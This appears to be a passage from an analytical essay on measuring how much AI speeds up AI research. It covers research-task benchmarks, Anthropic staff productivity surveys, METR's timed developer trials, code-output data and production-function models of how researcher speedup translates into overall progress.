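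Time horizons on software tasks with clear answers have passed a working day or two and are still growing. The longer tasks should narrow the error bars for a while. But if nobody has spent weeks on a task, its length is a guess, and any error in that guess carries over into the horizon. At four months per doubling, a suite with tasks eight times as long would delay saturation by only a year.

Models did much worse on the open-ended additions. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and researchers at METR, which does this work itself, judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who created CORE-Bench, welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

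### CoBench: diagnosing real failures

Anthropic responded to saturation with CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of a real problem that the company once had. Engineers spend much of their week on this kind of work, searching through logs and code to find out why training slowed down or a score dropped. The model has no metric to improve, as it would when speeding up a kernel, and most of what it looks at will be irrelevant. Anthropic treats a score of 85% as the point at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff on this measure.

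No model had come close by the time of the August 2026 Risk Report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) review of the report, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%.

The order of the first two is puzzling, because Mythos 5 is the later model and METR had found it generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview on hard software tasks. Either CoBench measures a skill that did not improve along with the rest, or the 4.5-point gap is due to chance. On a test of 100 problems, chance could easily explain it, since two equally good models would often differ by seven points through luck alone. Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview deserves some of the same caution. Mowshowitz calls that lead a big jump and contrasts it with Model 2's general capability score, which is ahead by only about a month's normal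 progress. He suggests that Anthropic may have specialized the model for internal work.

The test can still measure improvement, but perhaps not for long. Mythos Preview came out in April and the Risk Report covers events up to mid-July, so the best score rose by eight points in about three months. At that rate it would reach 85% around March 2027. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the last problems may be much harder than the first. Still, a developer that wants a year's notice would have to start on the next test now.

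A score of 85% would also not show that a model could replace the staff, for the same reason as with the earlier suites. Somebody had already noticed and eventually explained every problem in CoBench. A researcher also has to notice faults without being alerted to them, and sometimes decide that a fault isn't worth investigating. Finding out why an experiment failed is a different skill from thinking of a good experiment. Code comments and written accounts also record how old problems were fixed, and if these get into training data, a later model could recall an answer while appearing to work it out.

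### TasteVal: choosing experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth the effort. It matters for automated research because developers have a limited number of chips, and a researcher who picks better experiments gets more out of each chip. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research set out to measure part of this ability separately from coding. Their test has eight tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and defending a model against hostile prompts. They keep the details secret so that models can't be trained on them.

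Two agents split the work. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports back. The Researcher reads the report and chooses the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. It can see its solutions' scores on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

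The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the task's field, then did the Researcher's job under the same limits, with the same agent writing the code. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the baseline.

Their main measure is how much chip time a model saves:

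compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs for a given score / chip hours the model needs for the same score

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Since two runs rarely end on the same score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. They use the time at which the better run first reached that score and count the full 40 hours for the worse run. They then average over runs and tasks so that a multiplier of 4 on one task and a quarter on another average to 1.

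By this measure, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It therefore beat the best of the experts on average, but the margin is uncertain because results vary enormously between tasks. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an expert's run cost $9,123, including salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think the model could do even better with an expert's budget. When they made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and its runs cost about 50% more, but the interval for the increase included no gain.

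The rate of change is the more alarming result. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and compared only the quality of the final solutions, they found no significant acceleration. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The way the multiplier works may explain part of the difference. Progress on a task usually slows, so a small gain in score can take many hours late in a run. Suppose an expert and a model both get close to their final scores after ten hours of a 40-hour run and barely improve after that. The model's multiplier could be about 10/40, or a quarter, if it ends slightly below the expert, and 40/10, or 4, if it ends slightly above. A tiny improvement in the solution can therefore raise the multiplier sixteenfold. Averaging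 over eight tasks smooths this out, and the saving in chip time is real when it occurs. But the three-month doubling does not mean that models' research results are getting twice as good every three months.

TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, but a large part of taste lies in finding one. It also gives the model a fast and reliable score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the models were at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. Still, a drop of that size would take Opus 5.0 from slightly better than the experts to clearly worse.

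The experts were also handicapped, because they could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, as researchers at the leading companies now routinely do. TasteVal therefore compares a model with a person working without AI. It does not measure how much a person adds to the model, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether it still needs its researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had another model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted, along with about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, and it found nothing new to the literature in any of them. The experts' solutions contained nothing new either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% changed a known method in some structural way. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, in which case the test can't show whether models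 are capable of it.

In the transcripts, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then discarded any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. On a small task, this wastes some chip time, but in a large training program, a model that mistook noise for progress could send a company in the wrong direction for weeks.

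TasteVal should last longer than the older suites, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above what an expert achieves. The comparison with humans will stop being useful before the tasks do. A model with a multiplier of 40 would match the expert's full run in an hour of chip time, leaving little to measure. That is about four doublings from 2.3, or a year at the current rate. Jaffe and Sherburn already compare new models with older ones and convert the results into human terms. This extends the scale, but a multiplier of 200 reached through a chain of models would be weaker evidence of how a model compares with people than one measured against them directly.

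### Testing judgment about ideas

TasteVal doesn't test the ability to judge which research is worth doing. That ability is harder to score, because it can take years to find out who was right. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used the opinions of experienced researchers instead in *TASTE*, which is a separate test despite its similar name. They collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had models pick the better one in each. To get reliable answers, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements before giving final scores, and kept only the pairs the researchers felt strongly about. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

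Guessing would score 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from chance to human level. With only 92 pairs, this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the small numbers also mean one good model could quickly close most of the gap to human level. The test also has a low ceiling because it treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks every time it disagreed with them.

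METR's recent evaluations mix both kinds of test. For Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a set of conceptual arguments for the model to assess. The contest was also the main test behind METR's (2026) finding in November that the next model up, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely, but was not certain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. As models get better at tasks with checkable answers, conclusions about full automation depend more on a few small tests of judgment and on what the developer's own staff report.

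## Asking staff and timing them

The simplest way to find out how much AI speeds up researchers is to ask them. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in August 2025 and a twelvefold speedup in October 2026. Timing people with and without AI takes far more work. When METR did this in 2025, developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster.

### Five rounds of answers at Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that their productivity had risen by 50%, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

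The company then asked about individual models. The 18 heavy users it surveyed about Opus 4.5 reported a median productivity of about twice their normal level and a mean of over three times that level. In February 2026, it asked 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the model's system card, which lists estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. In other words, these staff thought AI made them between 1.3 and 8 times as productive, with a median of 2 times.

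In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of four times for the boost from Mythos Preview, The Decoder reports, though the company thinks the real number is a bit lower. In October, staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their own work by about 12 times on average, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, where staff voted with emoji reactions.

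| Date | Who answered | Model | Reported productivity or speed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude in general | 1.5 times |
| November 2025 | 18 heavy users | Opus 4.5 | median about 2, mean over 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 technical staff | Opus 4.6 | median 2, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 employees | Mythos Preview | median 4 |
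| October 2026 | staff who voted on Slack | best internal model | average about 12 |

Part of the rise in the last column may have nothing to do with the models, because Anthropic changed the sample and at least some of the method between rounds. Switching from a median to an average, for example, can raise the number by itself. But the models did improve a great deal over these fourteen months, so some of the increase is very likely real.

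In February 2026, the month of the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated the total speedup from AI at 15 to 20%, while the median employee in the survey reported 100%. Both estimates can be sincere, because the employees were judging their own work, whereas the total also includes time spent waiting for other things. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 70 days of waiting for experiments, making the researchers twice as fast would cut the total to 85 days, which is about 18% faster. Amodei was also estimating for the whole company, and the 16 people surveyed may not be typical of it.

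### Why the answers mislead

"Productivity" can mean several things, and a person's estimate depends heavily on which one they have in mind. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, distinguishes some of these meanings in its essay on the Mythos survey, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. An employee might estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another might estimate how many extra colleagues, also without AI, would be as useful as having AI. In the most demanding sense, productivity is how much faster everyone would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as well off with no AI at all.

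Ten extra colleagues are worth much less than working ten times as fast, because many steps in research depend on the step before. Ten people can run ten experiments at once only if no experiment depends on another's result. An employee with ten busy agents could therefore correctly answer "ten" when asked how many extra colleagues the agents are equivalent to, and "two" when asked how many times faster the work gets done.

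*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked about tasks that AI is well suited for. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said such a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, against 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The sample included 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026). But as with the coding in the earlier example, a fourfold speedup on tasks that used to fill 40% of the week makes the whole week's work go only about 1.4 times as fast.

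Some questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a staff questionnaire, also allow only imprecise answers. Employees estimate how much of their work involved AI a year earlier by choosing a band 20 percentage points wide. Someone at 21% and someone at 39% choose the same band, though one used AI almost twice as much as the other. The form begins by asking for the employee's name, which may make employees less candid about their employer's product.

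METR (2026) reviewed the February survey and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and with only 16 people surveyed, one answer is 6% of the sample. Such errors mattered because Anthropic used the survey in its verdict on the model's risk.

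Who answers a survey can matter as much as how many people answer. Heavy users presumably use AI so much because it helps them. An emoji poll attracts people with something to report, and they can see their colleagues' votes before casting their own.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

Staff in the August 2025 survey said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. Some of this work may be very useful, such as an experiment that used to be too much trouble. But if people estimate the time saved by comparing how long the work took with how long it would have taken by hand, they count hours that nobody would have spent.

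In an invented team of five, four people correctly say that AI makes them 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2 times as productive. The fifth spends 36 hours of the week on ordinary work, which AI doesn't speed up, and 4 hours on a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. In this fifth case, which METR uses, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the person appears to be 3.9 times as fast. The mean of the five answers is about 2 and the median is 1.5.

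But nobody on the team would have spent three weeks on that website. If it is worth as much to them as eight hours of ordinary work, the fifth person produced 44 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week, a gain of 10%. Replacing that person's 3.9 with 1.1 lowers the mean to 1.4 and the median to 1.3, so most of the team's apparent doubling came from the website.

A single high answer can also raise a mean substantially. If only one of the 16 people in the Opus 4.6 survey reported a gain of 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the mean to 152%. A median is less affected by extreme answers, but the October figure of 12 is an average, so a few very large votes could account for much of it.

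### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial avoided some of these problems by timing the work. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they intended to do on projects they already worked on. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have kept AI for the tasks it suited, which would have biased the comparison.

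The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

The slowdown is out of date, because the trial ran from February to June 2025, when many developers had not yet switched to coding agents, and it covered people working on code they knew well. The gap between what they believed and what METR measured is harder to dismiss. The developers thought they took a fifth less time with AI, which is 1.25 times their normal speed, but they took 19% more, which is 0.84 times. Their estimate was therefore about 1.5 times the measured speed. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size in February 2026, the doubling they reported was a gain of about a third. People with a year's experience of agents may judge more accurately, or they may do worse because it is hard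 to say how long a task took when several agents were working on different things.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no speedup, but METR thinks the true effect is probably larger than either estimate (METR, 2026).

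Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a trial that randomizes tasks requires them to do half their work that way. Some refused to take part in METR's trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

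For example, a developer might have eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 40 with AI, so AI doubles the developer's speed. But if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a time saving of only 10%.

METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing developers are probably the most active users of AI, and their speed matters most for judging what happens inside an AI company. Other faults had less effect on the result. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and others had trouble recording their hours because they did something else while an agent worked.

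*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the data and gives some idea of how large the selection effect could be. It starts from an overall speedup of 6% and finds effects between 5% and 25% depending on the context. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favor high speedups, gives 20%. That is still far below the doubling that Anthropic's heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported at about the same time. The two groups did different work, so the comparison does not prove that Anthropic's staff were wrong, but missing tasks alone do not explain a gap that large.

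METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter, better-paid trials, in which more people might agree to go without AI, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign AI use by developer instead of by task. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

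An easier method is to look at records of work already done. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. The transcripts cover only work done with AI, and they include tasks like the website in the example above. So a person can be 13 times as fast in the transcripts but far less than 13 times as productive overall, and Anthropic's Slack polls may overstate productivity in the same way.

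### A survey that asks about value

METR tried to write better questions in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. It ran the survey from February to April 2026 and published it in May. METR asked how much more value the workers produced with AI, as well as how much faster AI made their tasks. Value meant work that they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

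The survey asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of respondents' work. They estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value, compared with 3 times for speed. As METR had predicted, people claimed larger gains in speed than in value, which fits the idea that AI draws them into work that is quick but not very important.

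The answers were less consistent than METR had hoped. Someone who says last month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that one month without AI would have produced about half the value, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. People do not seem to have a stable estimate of how much AI helps them.

Other checks also suggest that the answers are too high. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They know about the 2025 trial and may have lowered their answers because of it, though they may have lowered them too much, or AI may help less with the work they do.

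The sample was not representative. METR recruited many participants through its staff's contacts and the code-sharing site GitHub, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. About half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The typical technical worker may gain less from AI than these respondents, but this group probably resembles the staff of an AI company more than a random sample would.

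METR advises AI companies to define exactly what they are measuring, to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey enough people. It would also ask managers, or staff who study productivity, before individual researchers. Managers see which work gets finished and which of it matters. Although they don't see how long each task took, that may not be much of a problem when the question is about value.

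Even perfectly accurate answers would miss some of AI's contribution. Researchers can report how much AI adds to their own work, but the progress from experiments that a model runs without help may not appear in anyone's answer. This omission will matter more as models work more independently.

### If the fourfold gain were real

When Anthropic published the result for Mythos Preview, it said that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model. In an essay, Redwood Research considers what would follow if the figure were true in the strictest sense, meaning that AI helped as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour.

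The essay's author would then expect full automation of coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4, and AI that matches human researchers in about 2.5 years instead of 5. Most of this change comes from the fact that a model that useful would have to be much closer to replacing researchers than the author had thought, so less work would remain. Faster progress would also shorten the timelines, since the author estimates that a true fourfold gain would nearly double Anthropic's overall pace.

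The author does not believe it. The essay's low-confidence best guess is that AI was as useful as working about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast in research engineering. It also suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. The author made these guesses without the company's internal data, and other outsiders are less skeptical. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone more than double researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code is as valuable as before. Others at METR disagree.

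The essay shows that Anthropic cannot treat the fourfold figure as both meaningful and unremarkable. This does not refute the figure, because an alarming conclusion can still be true. If the staff meant a fourfold gain in the demanding sense, the company should expect full automation of its research much sooner than most forecasters did. If they meant something weaker, such as faster work on the tasks they happened to give Claude, Anthropic should say so, and outsiders can learn little from the result about how close automation is.

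For this reason Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and what senior staff believe. It would prefer answers from employees who understand the different meanings of productivity and follow AI forecasting, even if they don't represent the company as a whole. METR's preference for managers similarly gives up some representativeness for better judgment. The risk in both cases is that people who think a lot about AI progress may share the same expectations. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

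### What a good survey can still show

Surveys remain one of the few ways to learn about models that a company uses internally but has not released. Outsiders cannot time developers using such a model, but employees can describe what it does for them within days of getting access. They can also report things that a speedup multiplier does not capture, such as which experiments they now run that they used to skip, or which parts of their job they still cannot hand over to the model.

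If surveys asked the same people the same question repeatedly, the trend in their answers would be more trustworthy than the level. If respondents always overestimate by half, each answer is too high, but the growth between answers is right. METR's respondents put AI's value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which would be an increase of about 50% in a year. However, they gave both answers in 2026, and people may remember the past as slower than it was. METR hopes to survey the same people again, and could then compare their forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027 with what they report at that time.

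A bias toward high answers also makes a low answer more informative than a high one. If staff who tend to overestimate reported a gain of only 10%, a company could be fairly confident that AI was not yet speeding up its researchers much. Answers of 4 and 12 neither rule out nor establish a dramatic speedup.

The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of AI at work goes to employers, and it suggests asking employers too. It also proposes that a future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month, which would give people a reason to think before naming a price. However, the people who depend most on AI might again decline to take part.

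## From faster researchers to faster progress

Code output and staff surveys measure different things, and neither directly measures the pace of progress. A speedup in coding shrinks at each step towards overall progress, because code is only part of a researcher's work, researchers' work is one input to software progress alongside the computation used for experiments, and software progress is only part of overall progress. On fairly standard assumptions, producing eight times as much code speeds up overall progress by about a third, and doubling the pace would require researchers to work about nine times as fast.

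### Eight times as much code

The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa at METR, it was 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic reports that it was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026.

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent before the release of Claude Code in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. But the share is a poor measure of productivity, because a company could have a model write all its code and still produce no more than before.

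The eightfold rise in output is more informative, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. METR (2026) likewise warned in July that it is difficult to infer research productivity from code production.

### From code to researcher speedup

Kwa attempted it in a note the same month. METR labels its notes as rough, and Claude checked the mathematics in this one, but a second person did not. The note uses researcher speedup in the demanding sense described earlier, which covers all of a researcher's activities.

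The simplest version treats research as a product of two kinds of work:

*Y* = *n*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*)

where *Y* is a researcher's output, *n* is the amount of code, *o* is the amount of everything else, such as thinking and writing, and *β* is the share of time that went on coding before AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. If code rises by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, dividing the new output by the old gives the researcher speedup, *U*:

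*U* = *M*^*β*

With *M* = 8 and half of the time on coding, *U* is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This formula assumes a particular elasticity of substitution, which is economists' measure of how easily code can replace other work. At zero, the two kinds of work are useful only in a fixed proportion, so extra code is worthless without extra thinking. An elasticity of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. Kwa tried a range of elasticities, assuming that researchers always divide their time in the most productive way, and worked out what else must be true if code output rose eightfold.

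| Elasticity | Speedup of coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which leaves them many more hours for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour explains the eightfold rise.

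An elasticity of zero is impossible under these assumptions. Even if coding took no time, someone who had spent half the week on it could at most double their other work, so code in a fixed proportion to that work could at most double too. The earlier example, in which coding 50 times as fast made a researcher only 1.6 times as fast, assumed such a fixed mix. Kwa argues that the mix must have changed, because there is far more code than a fixed mix would allow.

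The answer is stable partly by luck. Near an elasticity of 1, changing the elasticity shifts the answer in proportion to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* equals *e*², about 7.4, and 8 is close to that. If code output doubled again to 16 times the old level, the researcher speedup would range from 3.2 to almost 5 for elasticities between 0.5 and 2, compared with 2.75 to 2.91 now.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes coding much more than high-stakes coding. If each used to take half of coding time, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding by a factor of about 23 and high-stakes coding by a factor of 2.8 to explain the total. The researcher speedup would then be about 2.5, with a range of 2.3 to 2.7 across the splits Kwa finds plausible.

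### Where the estimate could fail

The share of researchers' time spent on coding affects the estimate far more than the elasticity does. Kwa set the share at one half because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, and did not vary it. In the simple formula, a share of 30% gives a speedup of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3. The estimate would fall below 2 if the share were less than a third.

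The eightfold increase is also an average over contributors, and the gains may be very uneven. Suppose one person in ten now merges 62 times as much code as before and the other nine merge twice as much. The average is still 8, but the formula gives the first person a speedup of 7.9 and the others 1.4, for an average of 2.1 instead of 2.8. The people with the largest increases may not be researchers. Kwa acknowledges that if the gains are concentrated in other jobs, research has sped up less.

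AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't. Kwa takes 1.83 as a shaky central estimate, which reduces the eightfold rise in output to 4.4-fold and the researcher speedup to about 2. This correction may be too large, because AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, output rose another 3.2-fold after that, and Kwa doubts that newer models are much wordier. Even if the earlier 2.5-fold rise was entirely extra lines that did nothing more, the later rise alone would give a speedup of 1.8.

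Low-value code is harder to correct for. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If researchers use their time well, code that AI writes 25 times as fast as a person could must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. Otherwise, they would do better to work on something else. But people may write code with agents because it is fun, and then this minimum no longer holds.

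Nate Rush, also at METR, agrees that a twofold speedup is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. The simple formula then gives a researcher speedup of about 1.6.

Kwa's own central estimate of about 2.5 already allows for some of these problems, but it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by checking how many lines of code its engineers could delete without losing anything useful, and how much of the new code goes into research.

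### From researchers to software progress

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be nothing worth running on it.

Researchers at the leading companies seem to have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and within a week one type of training was using 59% less chip time on models of that class. Other models took up about 85% of the freed time, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI says compute limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company's stock of compute had also grown, so AI may not be the only cause.

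The number of experiments per researcher then seems to have leveled off. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader pointed out that the charts in OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) show about eight times as much code per contributor but little further growth in experiments per researcher. Grendel1209 takes this as a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, whose models are not far ahead of OpenAI's. A flat count is weak evidence, because researchers can run larger experiments or choose better ones. Still, it is what one would expect if a shortage of chips were holding back researchers who can now write code much faster.

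A second Cobb-Douglas function describes how the two inputs combine:

*k* = *U*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*)

Here *k* is how many times faster software progress is with AI than without it, and *U* is again the researcher speedup. *E* is experiment compute as a multiple of what the company would have had on its old growth path, so *E* = 1 means the stock of chips is still growing as before. The exponent *a* sets how much researchers' work matters compared with chips.

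Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's fourfold survey result, uses 0.55 for *a*. With *E* = 1, a researcher speedup of 2 then makes software progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a speedup of 4 about 2.1 times as fast. He is unsure of the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more chips. If researchers work four times as fast, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast without extra compute, or 2.9 times as fast if experiment compute is double what it would have been. Working out the researcher speedup from the pace of progress therefore requires knowing how much compute the researchers had.

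In a harsher model, compute strictly limits output:

*k* = the smaller of *U* and *E*

With chips growing only as before, *k* stays at 1 however fast the researchers become. This can't be literally true, because a company in that position would gain nothing by hiring another researcher, and AI companies pay a great deal for researchers. But an intermediate model is harder to dismiss:

*k* = 1 / (*a*/*U* + (1 − *a*)/*E*)

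This has the same form as Amdahl's law, with experiments as the part that does not speed up. If *a* is 0.55 and *E* is 1, even infinitely fast researchers could make software progress at most 2.2 times as fast (1/0.45).

These formulas are hard to tell apart when speedups are small. If researchers work twice as fast, software progress is 1.46 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 1.38 times as fast under the intermediate model. If they work ten times as fast, it is 3.5 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 2.0 times as fast under the intermediate model. A company could therefore find that Cobb-Douglas fits its records well and still be badly wrong about the effect of larger speedups.

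Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for speedups below about thirtyfold. One argument for this view is that extra researchers would still have been useful a few years ago, when companies had perhaps a hundredth of today's compute. If compute was not the only limit then, a strict model implies that a hundredfold increase should have made labor the scarce input, and faster researchers should now help enormously. The argument is weaker if experiments have also grown a hundred times larger, since researchers would then be about as short of compute as before.

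### From software to the overall pace

If software accounts for a share *s* of normal progress and training compute grows as before, the overall pace rises, as shown earlier, by a factor

*P* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*

Setting *P* to 2 and solving for *k* gives the software speedup that a doubled pace requires:

*k* = 2 + (1 − *s*)/*s*

The last term is the ratio of compute growth to software growth, both in doublings per year. Software has to double its own contribution, which accounts for the 2, and also supply the extra growth that compute does not. With an even split, the ratio is 1 and *k* is 3, as in the earlier example. Anthropic's figures for 2018–2024 give 2.07 doublings a year for compute and 3.07 for software, so the ratio is 0.67 and *k* is about 2.7.

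The assumption that compute grows as before needs checking. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of training compute because it also covers serving customers. But if training compute had gone from tripling to quadrupling each year, software in the even-split example would need to improve only 2.7 times as fast, instead of 3, to double the pace of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's training-compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration.

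Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of progress, so ignoring compute's contribution makes it look too easy to reach. Using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, Kwa estimates that a researcher speedup of about 3.5 would reach the threshold, but that speedup only doubles software progress. If training compute grows as before, the overall pace would be 1.5 times as fast if software and compute contribute equally, or 1.7 times if software accounts for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes. Greenblatt includes compute and estimates that the threshold requires a researcher speedup of about 5.3.

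### From a doubled pace back to researchers

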